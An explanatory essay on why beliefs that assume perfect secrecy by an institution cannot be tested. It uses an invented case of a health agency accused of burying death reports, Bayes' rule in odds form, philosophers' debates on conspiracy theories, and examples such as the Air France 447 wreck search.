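# Unfalsifiable conspiracy reasoning: why assuming perfect secrecy makes any belief about a powerful institution impossible to test

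## What does it mean for a belief about a secret to be untestable?

An unfalsifiable conspiracy belief is a belief that a government, company or agency has secretly done wrong, held in such a way that no evidence can count against it. The believer attributes every missing document and contrary finding to a cover-up. Such beliefs are hard to deal with because institutions do sometimes hide misconduct, and the people who hide it often keep the records. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Karl Popper put the subject on the philosophical agenda, and continuous debate about it began in the 1990s.

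In an invented example, Martin believes that a national health agency buried reports of deaths from a blood thinner it had approved. An outside auditor finds no sign of missing reports in the agency's files. Martin says the agency hid them before the auditor came. The agency's director denies burying any reports, and Martin answers that the agency is still hiding them, since a guilty director would say the same. Then a journalist spends four months talking to current and former staff and finds nobody who ever saw such a report. Martin says the agency hid them from her too.

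Each of these answers is plausible, because officials have destroyed files, guilty people issue denials, and good reporters miss stories. The problem becomes clear only when someone asks Martin what the auditor or the journalist could have found that would have made him less sure, and he cannot think of anything.

### Accusations, cover-up claims and self-sealing beliefs

A conspiracy is a plan by a group to do something wrongful or self-serving while keeping it hidden. Philosophers often use a broader definition that requires only a group, secrecy and a shared goal, but this would include friends planning a surprise party, so some add a condition about motives. Conspirators need not be very powerful. Brian Keeley (1999) points out in *Of Conspiracy Theories* that they act in secret because others would stop them if they acted openly.

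Most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories use the term neutrally, for any explanation that involves a conspiracy. In ordinary speech it is close to an insult, and some of them worry that the insult helps powerful people dismiss true charges. To avoid this dispute, this report uses "accusation" to mean the specific claim that an institution did a specific wrong, here that the agency buried the reports. In formulas, the accusation is written as H, for hypothesis.

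A cover-up claim is the further claim that the accused are hiding or faking the evidence. Martin has now claimed that somebody emptied the files, that the director lied, and that staff who knew the truth kept it from the journalist. These are separate claims about what particular people did, and each could be false even if the accusation is true. For example, the agency may never have logged the reports, so that the auditor saw files nobody had touched, and the director may know nothing about it.

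Claiming a cover-up is not a fault in itself, because anyone who believes in a conspiracy should expect the conspirators to have left some misleading evidence, as the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano observes in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (2021). The fault is using the belief itself to explain away any evidence against it, which makes the belief self-sealing. In *Conspiracy Theories* (2009), the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule describe how this "self-sealing quality" works. People who credit the accused with extraordinary powers to plan, control others and keep secrets have little reason to listen to a critic, because the critic may be an agent of the accused or a dupe.

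Napolitano calls a belief "self-insulated" if no evidence that the believer might meet in normal circumstances would change their mind. The definition is limited to normal circumstances because a trip back in time or the word of an all-knowing oracle would persuade almost anybody, and a belief that only an oracle could change is still self-insulated for practical purposes. A belief can also be self-insulated if the believer later drifts away from it, as long as evidence had nothing to do with the change.

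On this account, whether a belief is sealed depends on how a person holds it, so two people can make the same accusation word for word while only one of them holds it in a sealed way. Napolitano imagines someone who thinks that acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug companies have hidden the proof. If that person would start to doubt after learning that the original source was unreliable, or after acupuncture failed to cure a flu, the belief is open to revision, however odd it seems. Martin's sister Ines might be like this. She also thinks that the agency buried the reports, but she would drop the idea if hospitals' own records showed no unusual number of deaths among patients on the drug.

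Real conspiracies exist. In the Watergate affair, officials of Richard Nixon's Republican party, acting for the White House, bugged the Democratic National Committee, and the people who suspected a plot were right. Keeley used the case against his own first attempt to pick out the theories that nobody should believe. He had listed five marks of them:

- they contradict an official account;
- they allege a sinister purpose;
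- they tie together events that seem unrelated;
- they concern well-guarded secrets;
- they lean on stray facts that the official account contradicts or leaves unexplained.

Watergate has all five. Keeley concluded that no such list could separate good accusations from bad ones in advance. The involvement of powerful people and a secret plan is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an accusation, and it is better to look at how its holder treats evidence.

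### Falsifiability

The classic account of testing comes from Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, which returns to a problem that had occupied him since 1919, how to distinguish science from pseudo-science. He answered that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, a property he called falsifiability. In his view, the more a theory rules out, the better it is.

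Popper's model of a testable theory was Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implied that the sun bends light from distant stars, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place. Those stars are normally invisible by day, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed by the risk involved, since the theory would have been refuted if the shift had been absent.

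Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. He once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper later considered a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Inferiority feelings explain both, since the first man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper came to see this perfect fit as a weakness, though Adler's admirers saw it as a strength, because a theory that fits every possible outcome gains no support from any of them. Martin's accusation has the same weakness, since it fits a clean audit and would have fitted a damning one at least as well.

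Popper also saw that people can make a testable theory untestable. When a test goes against it, its admirers can add an assumption just to explain the result away, or reinterpret the theory so that the result no longer contradicts it. He thought this was always possible, but that it lowered or destroyed the theory's scientific standing. Martin's talk of emptied files looks like a rescue of this kind, since he had never mentioned them until the auditor found nothing.

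Keeley noticed something stranger. Conspiracy theories, he wrote, were the only theories he knew whose believers count the evidence against them as support. The more the authorities produce in support of their account, the more the believer remarks on how badly they must want everyone to accept it. Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* (2020) gives an example from the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists published a statement in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, saying that the virus came from wildlife. Taken at face value this counts against the accusation that the pandemic was an act of biological warfare. A believer can reply that the scientists are part of the plot, and the statement becomes one more sign of how far the plot reaches. (The accusation that the virus escaped from a laboratory by accident is a different one, and needs its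 own evidence.)

*On epistemic black holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2024) traces the reversal to the content of the belief. Anyone who supposes that clever agents are trying to avoid detection should expect to find no evidence of them, and even some evidence against them. Keeley did not condemn the reversal outright, since people under investigation sometimes do plant false evidence. Martin has not gone that far yet, because he has only refused to count the audit. He would be reversing it if he said that such tidy files show how much the agency had to hide.

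### False, untested and self-sealing

People often call an accusation untestable when they mean that it is false, or that nobody has checked it. These are different complaints.

A false claim can be testable, and anyone who has shown a claim to be false has tested it. Popper thought that Marx's early predictions of a coming social revolution were testable and had turned out to be false. If Ines goes to the hospitals and finds no excess of deaths, she has likewise tested her accusation and found it false.

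An untested claim is one that nobody has checked yet, although its holder can say what a check would look like. Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight was untested until astronomers photographed the 1919 solar eclipse. Many claims about secrets are like this. Suppose the law keeps an agency's internal letters closed for thirty years. An accuser who says now what the letters will show, and agrees to drop the accusation if they don't show it, holds a belief that is untested but still testable.

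A self-sealing belief can't be tested because the believer has an answer ready for every result. If the letters were opened, Martin would say that somebody had replaced them. A belief can also start out testable and become self-sealing later. Popper argued that failed predictions had refuted Marx's theory, but that Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed, which made the theory impossible to refute.

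A self-sealing belief may still be true. Popper considered Freud's and Adler's theories untestable but did not doubt that much of what they said was important. Sunstein and Vermeule give the example of a person who correctly believes that there are fires inside the earth, but only because the god Vulcan said so in a dream. Martin may be right about the agency in the same way, but he would be just as confident if the agency were innocent.

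### Bayes' rule in odds form

An audit is rarely as decisive as the eclipse test in Popper's example. Competent auditors miss things, so a clean report should make a reasonable person somewhat less suspicious without settling the matter. Working out how much less takes a little probability theory.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes by Jeremy Orloff and Jonathan Bloom (2022), uses the example of rain. Odds of 2, or "2 to 1", mean that rain is twice as probable as no rain, so the probability of rain is 2/3. In general, the probability of a claim is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

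The prior is the probability, or the odds, that a person gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the figure afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. With E for the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

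posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. It comes from writing Bayes' theorem once for H and once for its denial, then dividing one line by the other. The overall probability of the evidence, which is often hard to estimate, appears in both lines and cancels. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* explains that the starting probability can remain a matter of judgement, but the way it should change with new information does not. Two people who have very different opinions of the health agency but agree on the likelihood ratio of an audit should multiply their odds by the same number.

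The University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds* gives an example from sport. Of 10,000 athletes, 200 use a banned drug, so the prior odds that any one of them is doping are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. An athlete tests positive, and a positive result is 19 times as probable from a user as from a clean athlete. The posterior odds are therefore 19 to 49, which is a probability of 19/(19 + 49), or about 28 per cent.

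If 200 of 10,000 athletes are doping, a test that catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean athletes will flag 190 users and 490 clean athletes. Users therefore make up about 28 per cent of the 680 positives. A positive result is strong evidence of doping, with a likelihood ratio of 19, and it raises the probability from 2 per cent to 28. The athlete is still more likely to be clean because so few athletes dope.

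Orloff and Bloom explain that evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if the pieces are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false. This condition matters when the claim is about a secret. If one official both emptied the files and warned the staff to keep quiet, the auditor and the journalist found nothing for the same reason, and treating their reports as two independent checks overstates the evidence in the agency's favor.

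To use the rule on the audit, Martin needs to estimate the probability of a clean report if the agency buried the deaths and the probability if there was nothing to bury. Someone with little faith in auditors might put the first at one half and the second at nearly 1. The ratio is then about one half, so the clean report should roughly halve the odds that the accusation is true. Martin's claim that the agency emptied the files in time implies that the first probability is much higher than one half. He may be right, and he could look for evidence, such as gaps in the numbering of the files or a clerk who remembers the boxes leaving.

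The believer in Keeley's observation takes the clean audit as a sign of guilt. That requires a ratio above 1, meaning that a guilty agency would be more likely than an innocent one to produce a clean report. This can be true, for instance when an office with notoriously messy records suddenly hands over a perfect set. But showing that it is true takes some fact about the office, and Martin has none. He would have treated any clean audit as a sign of guilt.

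## Why does assuming perfect secrecy protect any accusation at all?

Martin can explain away the audit, the director's denial and the journalist's four months of interviews. He has never said how good the health agency would have to be at hiding things, but anyone who can explain away every result is in effect assuming that the agency makes no mistakes. Under this assumption of perfect secrecy, everything that anyone can observe looks the same whether the accusation is true or false. A guilty agency's files look like an innocent one's, its staff talk as innocent staff would, and the hospitals' figures are no different.

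### A likelihood ratio of 1

Take any observation E, such as the clean audit. Under perfect secrecy, E is just as probable if the agency buried the reports as if it did not:

P(E if H is true) = P(E if H is false)

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and Bayes' rule gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × 1 = prior odds

The same steps work if E is a denial, a court ruling or a leaked letter instead of an audit. They also work for ten years of audits, denials and rulings taken together, whether or not the pieces are independent, because the assumption covers everything observable. Napolitano calls such evidence "irrelevant". If Martin gave the accusation a probability of 60 per cent at the start, he should still give it 60 per cent after seeing all this evidence. A reader who began at 2 per cent should still be at 2, so reading the same documents should not bring them any closer to agreeing.

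Accusers tend to overlook that evidence can't strengthen the belief either. Suppose Martin also mentions a nurse who remembers sending in a death report that no longer exists. If such a nurse is more likely to turn up when the agency is guilty than when it is innocent, then a guilty agency doesn't look exactly like an innocent one, and its secrecy isn't perfect. Martin therefore can't cite the nurse as evidence and also assume perfect secrecy. If he gives up that assumption, the audit and the interviews may count as evidence too.

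So secrecy never supports an accusation. A clean audit is a sign of guilt only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that a guilty agency is more likely than an innocent one to get one. Perfect concealment only makes the two equally likely to. At most, it stops the evidence from lowering Martin's belief, and he still needs a reason for holding that belief in the first place.

### Accusations that contradict each other

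Suppose a town's tap water runs clean and nobody falls ill. One resident believes that on a certain night in March the health agency poisoned the reservoir with an undetectable substance that causes harm decades later. The woman next door holds a contradictory belief, that on the same night the agency caught a stranger about to poison the reservoir, stopped him before anything went into the water, and kept quiet to avoid a panic.

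Suppose one neighbor believes the agency secretly poisoned the town, and another believes it secretly saved the town. If the agency left no trace, the evidence is the same either way: the water tests come back normal, the hospital sees nothing unusual and the agency says that nothing happened. When a sceptic points to the lack of evidence, both neighbors can reply that the agency is hiding it, and the reply works equally well for each. Assuming perfect secrecy therefore protects a flattering or neutral belief about the agency just as well as it protects an accusation.

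The probabilities of theories that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so ten of them can't average more than 10 per cent each. If there is a 70 per cent chance that nothing happened at the reservoir, ten rival stories about that night share the remaining 30 per cent, an average of 3 per cent each. Something known about the people involved may make one story more likely than that. But a person who is 90 per cent sure of one story has only 10 per cent left for the other nine. Believers in those nine could also cite secrecy, so the person needs some other reason that favors their story over the rest.

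### What the assumption costs

Anyone who assumes perfect secrecy is claiming that the people involved removed or disguised every trace of what they did, and that claim, like any other, has a probability.

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, gives a general reason to think that this probability is usually low. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's idea that an event almost always leaves many separate effects, and that a small part of them is enough to show that it happened. Carol Cleland, a philosopher of science, applied the idea to the perfect crime. The criminal would have to deal separately with footprints, fingerprints, skin particles and disturbed dust, since wiping away one does nothing to the others. A conspiracy should be harder to hide than a crime by one person, because several people have to plan and coordinate it over time. If the agency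 buried reports of deaths, the doctors who wrote them may have kept copies, the manufacturer may have received its own, and some families will remember being asked questions.

Boudry's main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Al-Qaeda tried to cover its tracks, but the CIA and the FBI together had enough information to work out the plot beforehand. They failed to share it. On the evening of the attacks, the director of the CIA could already tell the president who was responsible. The rival accusation is that the US government destroyed the Twin Towers with explosives. Demolition experts say that preparing a large building this way takes weeks or months, so dozens or even hundreds of people would have had to take part without any visitor noticing or any participant confessing since.

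He accepts that traces fade with time and that some events are too small to leave many. He also sees that historians know only about the conspiracies that came to light, so the known cases may make conspirators look clumsier than they are. This last problem is serious and makes any estimate of how often concealment succeeds uncertain, but it doesn't make the probability of success 1, which is the figure Martin needs.

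Martin's neighbour Tom has no strong feelings about the agency and gives the accusation a prior of 10 per cent. He thinks that if the agency is guilty, there is a 5 per cent chance that it has hidden everything perfectly. If its concealment was anything less than perfect, he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that some trace would have surfaced by now. No trace has. A guilty agency could have arrived at this silence by hiding everything perfectly, or by hiding things imperfectly and being lucky:

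P(silence if H is true) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24

If the agency is innocent, there is no evidence to surface, so the probability of silence is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.24. Tom's prior odds were 1 to 9, so his posterior odds are 0.24 to 9, and his belief falls to 0.24/9.24, or about 2.6 per cent.

Suppose 1,000 agencies face accusations like this one, and 100 of them are guilty. Five of the guilty agencies hide everything perfectly. Of the other 95, 76 leave a trace that somebody finds, and 19 have not been caught so far. That leaves 924 agencies about which nobody has found anything, and 24 of them, or 2.6 per cent, are guilty.

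If Tom had assumed perfect secrecy, as Martin does, he would have stayed at 10 per cent. His answer depends on how probable he thinks perfect concealment is, and on how quickly the imperfect kind fails:

| What Tom assumes about a guilty agency | Chance of silence if guilty | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment is certain to be perfect | 1 | 10% |
| 50% chance of perfect concealment, otherwise an 80% chance of a trace by now | 0.60 | 6.25% |
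| 5% chance of perfect concealment, otherwise an 80% chance of a trace by now | 0.24 | 2.6% |
| 5% chance of perfect concealment, otherwise a trace is certain by now | 0.05 | 0.55% |

The example ignores the misleading rumors and odd-looking documents that innocent agencies also attract. If one innocent agency in ten would have attracted some by now, the probability of silence given innocence is 0.9, and Tom's belief falls to 2.9 per cent, which is hardly different.

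As the years pass and more people look, the 19 lucky agencies get caught, but the five perfect ones remain. Tom's belief can therefore never fall below 5 in 905, or about 0.55 per cent, however long the silence lasts. Martin is partly right, because some guilty institutions may look exactly like innocent ones forever, and a sensible person shouldn't let the probability fall to zero.

Silence also supports part of Martin's view. Of the 100 guilty agencies, five hid everything perfectly. Those five are among the 24 that are still silent, so their share has risen from 5 to 21 per cent. As the silence goes on, it is therefore reasonable to think that if the agency did it, it hid it well. Martin's mistake is to treat concealment as certain from the start, which puts back the 76 guilty agencies that the silence has already ruled out.

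Tom's 5 per cent is a guess, and the right figure depends on the accusation. An official who deletes one message alone may well leave no trace, so finding nothing means little. Burying hundreds of reports from many hospitals is more likely to leave evidence, so finding none counts more against the accusation. Measured rates of leaking and facts about the particular agency can help with the estimate. If Tom learned that its staff may destroy their correspondence whenever they like, he could raise his 5 per cent, because he would have a reason other than the silence itself.

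Believers often assume more secrecy a little at a time, so it's hard to see how much they are assuming overall. Boudry describes this happening after the assassination of President John F. Kennedy in 1963. The idea that Lee Harvey Oswald shot him on somebody's orders requires only a few conspirators. But the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, concluded that Oswald acted alone, so the believer has to suppose that the commission joined the cover-up or chose not to look. Explaining why nobody has exposed the commission requires an even larger plot, which should have left more traces.

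Martin's additions work the same way. Suppose a guilty agency had one chance in two of emptying the files before the auditor came. Suppose too that, if it did, there was one chance in four that every employee who knew would keep it from the journalist. Martin's story needs both, so it has one chance in eight even if the agency is guilty. The director's denial barely lowers that chance, since nearly any guilty director would deny the accusation.

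### Rival theories that fit the same evidence

Boudry uses the ease of these explanations to argue against conspiracy theories in general. (He reserves that term for the defective kind and readily agrees that history is full of real conspiracies.) He gives a recipe that he says will work for any event. Theorists treat the accepted account as a cover story or, if it already contains a conspiracy, say that somebody else staged that conspiracy as a distraction. Next, they collect the loose ends, which every historical account has, and look for a party that gained from what happened. After that, believers can protect the theory by blaming the culprits for any missing or contrary evidence. Even Watergate has been explained this way. In one version, Nixon was innocent and his enemies staged the break-in to get him out of the White House.

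The same reasoning works for any culprit, so it also produces rival theories about the same event. Boudry cites a Gallup poll from 2013, fifty years after John F. Kennedy's assassination, in which 61 per cent of Americans said that Oswald had not acted alone. Thirteen per cent blamed the Mafia and another 13 per cent the federal government, while smaller groups named the CIA, Fidel Castro, Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union, the Ku Klux Klan or J. Edgar Hoover. If any of these could have hidden its own part and planted evidence against the others, no evidence can rule any of them out. Boudry contrasts this with documented conspiracies such as Watergate, where independent lines of evidence point to the same people.

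Harris (2018), in *What's Epistemically Wrong with Conspiracy Theorising?*, argues that any number of conspiratorial explanations will fit the data, so the data support them all equally. He nonetheless agrees with Keeley that being unfalsifiable is not enough reason to reject a conspiracy theory.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen rejects this inference. He thinks each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own merits, and first answered Harris in *Is Conspiracy Theorizing Really Epistemically Problematic?* (2020). He later objected, to both Harris and Boudry, that a theory can be compatible with the evidence without being well supported by it. Theories differ in how probable they were to begin with, and adjusting a theory to fit an awkward fact usually makes it less probable. Two rival theories that have both been adjusted to fit all the evidence will seldom have lost the same amount of probability.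 Hagen adds that people can adjust any theory in this way, including scientific ones.

Bayes' rule helps to sort out who is right. To compare two rival theories, H₁ and H₂, on the same evidence:

posterior odds of H₁ against H₂ = prior odds of H₁ against H₂ × P(E if H₁ is true) / P(E if H₂ is true)

If both theories assume perfect secrecy, the last fraction is 1 and the odds between them never change. Harris is then right, in a narrow sense, that the evidence supports both theories equally, since it supports neither. Hagen is right that this doesn't make them equally probable. A reasonable person might think it twenty times as probable that the agency foiled a poisoning as that it poisoned its own town, and no water test result would change that ratio.

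Boudry's argument still shows that no further investigation can settle a dispute between theories of this kind. He anticipates the point about science in a footnote. Scientists also face rival theories that fit the same data, but the next observation may rule one of them out, whereas rival conspiracy theories can be made to fit that observation too. People who disagree about Castro and the Mafia, but grant both perfect secrecy, can only argue about who had the better motive or opportunity. Those are reasonable things to argue about, but they concern the priors. To go further, people would have to give up the assumption of perfect secrecy for at least one of the suspects.

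Hagen is also right that the ease of inventing conspiracy theories is no objection to a particular accusation that has its own evidence and needs only a modest cover-up. Boudry's rule of thumb is to reject a conspiracy theory once only conspirators of superhuman skill and power could save it from refutation, and he thinks almost all the popular ones fail this test. Hagen answers that many unofficial accusations turned out to be true without requiring superhuman conspirators, including one about the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He adds that a large organization can hide something when only a few people know about it and the others follow instructions in good faith.

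Neither of them counts how many popular theories would pass the rule, so that part of the disagreement is unresolved. Hagen's remark about unwitting helpers is a good reason to raise Tom's 5 per cent in some cases. Its force is limited, though, because people who don't know they are keeping a secret have no reason to guard it and will often tell an investigator what they saw.

Boudry makes a further point that does not depend on this dispute. People now allege a hidden plot after practically every major event, and after a terrorist attack the claim that the government staged it can appear within minutes. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a claim follows 95 per cent of events that had a hidden plot behind them and 90 per cent of events that did not. The mere fact that people are making the claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and should change almost nobody's mind. A named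 witness or a document that comes with the claim is separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because people always make such claims.

### Teapots, dragons and brains in vats

Philosophers discussed claims that fit every possible observation long before they wrote about conspiracy theories. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find, and said that nobody should have to believe in it just because nobody could disprove it. Carl Sagan imagined a man who says that a dragon lives in his garage. The man says it is invisible, so a visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, and the man replies that it floats. He also says that its fire gives off no heat and that paint won't stick to it because it has no body. The man answers one test at a time, much as Martin does.

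The most extreme case is the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, that I am a brain in a laboratory and scientists with a computer are feeding me all my experiences. Any test I carried out would be one of those experiences. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, accepts that no experience would force a determined sceptic to give up this hypothesis, but argues that it is still a very bad explanation of the experiences we have. The way it fails as an explanation depends on how detailed the hypothesis is.

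In its broad form, the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is only that scientists are stimulating a brain, which leaves open what they make it experience. Huemer had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points with randomly chosen colors 200 times, and every picture looked like static. Nearly all possible sequences of experience would be just as meaningless, so if the brain could be getting any of them, it would be extremely unlikely to get an orderly one like ours. A sceptic may object that the scientists would not choose at random. Huemer replies that they could still have many aims, such as giving the brain pleasure, making it laugh, or showing it nothing but purple. Few of these aims would lead them to simulate an ordinary life, and doing that without a visible fault would take extraordinarily skilled programmers.

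The sceptic can then narrow the hypothesis and say that these scientists want to simulate an ordinary life and do it flawlessly. Now it fits our experience as well as anything could. But the new hypothesis is the old one with an improbable addition, so its prior is lower:

P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(experience like ours if broad)

The improbability has moved from the likelihood to the prior, and the sceptic is no better off.

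Tom's sums have the same structure. The broad accusation, that the agency buried the reports, however well it hid them, has a prior of 10 per cent. It becomes less likely when nobody finds anything, because the probability of finding nothing if the agency were guilty is only 0.24. The narrow accusation is that the agency buried the reports and hid them perfectly. Finding nothing doesn't make it less likely, but its prior is only 10 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. Martin combines the broad accusation's prior with the narrow accusation's protection from the lack of evidence, but no single claim has both.

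The comparison has limits that favour the accuser. Huemer has to assign probabilities to brains in vats without any record of such brains, so he relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. He acknowledges that many philosophers doubt that we can know probabilities in this way. We don't need the principle to judge a health agency, because officials have buried reports before, and the known cases give an accusation a far higher starting probability than a teapot in space. Comparing an accusation to the teapot is fair if its holder has an answer for every test, but not as a judgement of how probable the accusation was in the first place.

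Even an untestable claim may deserve a probability above zero. In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel assigns a probability of about 1 per cent to all radically sceptical scenarios combined, including that he is a brain in a vat, that he is dreaming, and that he came into existence a few moments ago. He thinks that most people give such scenarios too little weight by neglecting them entirely.

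Direct evidence also gives an accuser a way out that the sceptic lacks. Cardiff University's essay on the conspiracy theorist points out that nothing in principle prevents direct evidence of a conspiracy, meaning evidence that didn't begin as contrary evidence and get reinterpreted. Someone who has enough of it may then use the conspiracy to explain other things away. If a retired clerk comes forward with copies of the death reports, the agency's secrecy was never perfect, and Martin can drop the assumption and argue from the copies.

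## What do silence, missing records and denials show?

Usually no clerk comes forward, so people who suspect the health agency have to reason from things like an audit it won't release, a year of files that no longer exist, or a bare denial. Silence can be a sign of innocence, as Tom took it, or of guilt, as Martin is tempted to take it, depending on the case. But nobody can consistently treat both silence and disclosure as signs of guilt.

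### Belief before and after looking

Write E for a piece of evidence that an investigation may or may not find. The prior of the accusation H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line holds because the investigation either finds E or doesn't, and the second rewrites each part using the definition of conditional probability. P(H if E) and P(H if not-E) are the two possible posteriors, so the prior is their average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average can't be lower than both of its numbers, so if silence would raise the probability of guilt, disclosure of E must lower it.

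Tom's sums follow this pattern. He began at 10 per cent and thought there was a 7.6 per cent chance that a trace would surface, which would have taken him to 100 per cent. If no trace surfaced, which he thought 92.4 per cent likely, he would fall to 2.6 per cent. The average of 100 and 2.6, weighted by those chances, is 10, where he started. Silence lowered his estimate by only 7.4 percentage points because he expected it, whereas a trace would have raised it by 90.

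Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and illustrated it with the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described in 1631 how the accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as well, because they believed witches like to seem virtuous. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of each pair of arguments, but Spee had met enough of the condemned to hear both. The 1942 argument that an absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself ominous had the same fault.

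Yudkowsky's remedy, which scientists also use, is to write down beforehand what each result would mean. If Martin thinks tidy files point to guilt, he must also think messy files point to innocence, and he should say so before the auditor opens the cabinet.

After an audit, though, the agency may publish a clean report, a damning one or nothing. A suspicious person may reasonably take both the damning report and the silence as bad signs. The clean report then has to count in the agency's favour, because it is the only outcome left.

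The rule also applies only to what people expect of their own beliefs. Suppose an audit has an even chance of exposing a guilty agency and never accuses an innocent one. Martin, who thinks the agency is 60 per cent likely to be guilty, sees a 30 per cent chance that the audit will expose it and make Tom certain of its guilt, and a 70 per cent chance that a clean report will lower Tom's estimate from 10 per cent to about 5. On average, he expects Tom to end up at about 34 per cent. An accuser can therefore reasonably demand an inquiry in the hope of convincing other people, but Martin can't expect the audit to make him more suspicious, on average, than he already is.

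### How good was the search?

Accusers often answer a failed investigation by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. By the averaging rule this is false whenever the search had some chance of success, though the effect may be tiny. Suppose a search would find evidence with probability d if the accusation is true, and would find none if it is false. Then:

likelihood ratio of finding nothing = 1 − d

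Suppose Tom gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and somebody makes a phone call that would have a one in ten chance of turning up evidence if it were. If the call turns up nothing, he should lower his estimate to 9.1 per cent. A failed search that had an even chance of success should lower it from 10 per cent to 5.3, and one that had a 99 per cent chance should lower it to 0.1. The saying is strictly true only when d is zero, either because nobody looked or because they looked where the evidence could not have been.

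If a drug kills one patient in a thousand, a trial with 20 patients has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a death, so a trial without one tells us little about whether the drug is safe. A trial with 10,000 patients would almost certainly see several deaths, so seeing none would be strong evidence that the drug's death rate is lower than that.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how carefully people can estimate d. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and three underwater searches over the next year failed to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used these failures to make a map of probabilities for the French investigators. They began with 75,000 equally weighted possible positions. After each failed search, they multiplied each position's weight by the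 chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. The multiplication didn't change the weights of unsearched positions, so their share of the total grew.

In the first underwater search, two ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on the plane's two recorders. The team put the chance of hearing a working beacon at 0.9, and the chance that any one beacon had survived the crash at 0.8. The ships' chance of hearing at least one beacon was therefore 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The team gave more weight to the lower figure and used 0.77. Silence from the beacons therefore reduced the weight of the places the ships had covered to 23 per cent of its earlier value, without ruling them out.

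The team also had to account for the fact that search aircraft saw no floating debris for almost six days after the crash. This seemed so unlikely that they put a probability of 0.7 on the search having been ineffective for reasons they didn't know. Martin makes the same kind of excuse when he says that the auditor missed something. But the team gave their excuse a probability of only 0.7, so the failed search still counted as some evidence against the areas searched.

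They still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011 searchers found the wreck within a week, in an area that the second map marked as highly probable and that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a full battery, it gave no signal. The crash had probably silenced both beacons, so the lack of a signal had been misleading. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the chance of beacon failure and the wreck's position together, in a single map that reflected their doubts about the beacons.

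The agency's case differs from the search for a wreck in two ways. A wreck has to be somewhere, so a failed search in one place makes the other places more probable. The agency may never have buried any reports, and each competent search that fails makes that more probable too. The second difference favours Martin, because guilty officials may evade the searchers and a wreck does not. An auditor is less likely to succeed against people who are hiding something than the auditor's ordinary record suggests.

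There are still ways to check whether a search would find what is there. The sonar operators knew that their equipment worked because it had picked up objects as small as oil drums. Likewise, an auditor who finds misfiled invoices and two unlogged complaints has shown that the search can find things. A stricter test would be to put a few dummy death reports in the files beforehand and count how many the auditor finds.

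### When would an innocent agency speak?

Silence is evidence of guilt when an innocent party would probably have spoken. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) shows how strong this inference can be, using the example of a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer does best to assume that the missing data are very unfavourable. The salesman, knowing this, does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality.

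*Silence is Safest* (2018), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains the reasoning as an "unraveling". Suppose five hospitals have inspection scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the public has seen none of them. People assume that each hospital is average, a 3, so the hospitals with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. The silent ones now average 2, so the hospital with a 3 publishes as well. The remaining two average 1.5, so the hospital with a 2 publishes, and everyone can work out that the last hospital scored 1.

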